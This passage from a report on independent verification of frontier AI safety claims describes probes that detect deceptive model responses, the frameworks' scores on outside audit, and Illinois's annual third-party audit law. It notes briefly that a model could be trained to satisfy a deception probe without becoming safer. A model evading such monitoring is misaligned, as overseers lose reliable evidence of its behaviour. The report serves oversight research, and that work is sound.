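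Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Their pilot would combine probes with two other methods: disabling internal components to see which ones matter, and comparing the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work in a secure environment, apply minimum standards that the developer could not lower, and publish the result whatever it was.

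They consider parts of this feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. They also concede that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. For now, internal evidence can make a supported verdict more credible but cannot replace tests of the model's behavior.

### What frameworks and laws require

Developers' own frameworks promise little outside verification. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Several criteria concern outsiders:

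| Commitment | Highest scores |
|---|---|
| External audit or review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Outsiders repeat capability tests | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify security measures | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders verify safeguards against misuse | OpenAI and G42 25% |
| Outsiders report findings without interference | All twelve 0% |

The last row matters most for narrow claims. If the developer can silence an auditor, the auditor may find that a model fails in condition 8 while the public reads only about conditions 1 to 4. The high scores for external audit also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's audit covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had followed its procedures without checking whether its conclusions were right.

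Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise in their frameworks, but a company may do more or less than it promises. They disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped G42 write its framework. Their score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy. The current version requires outside review only for some reports.

Illinois has gone further than the companies with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It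 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Washington Examiner, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). For a company at that threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue.

A compliance audit is only as strict as the rules it checks. If a framework lets the developer choose the test conditions, an auditor could truthfully report every year that the developer had followed the framework, even if the developer never tested the other eight conditions.
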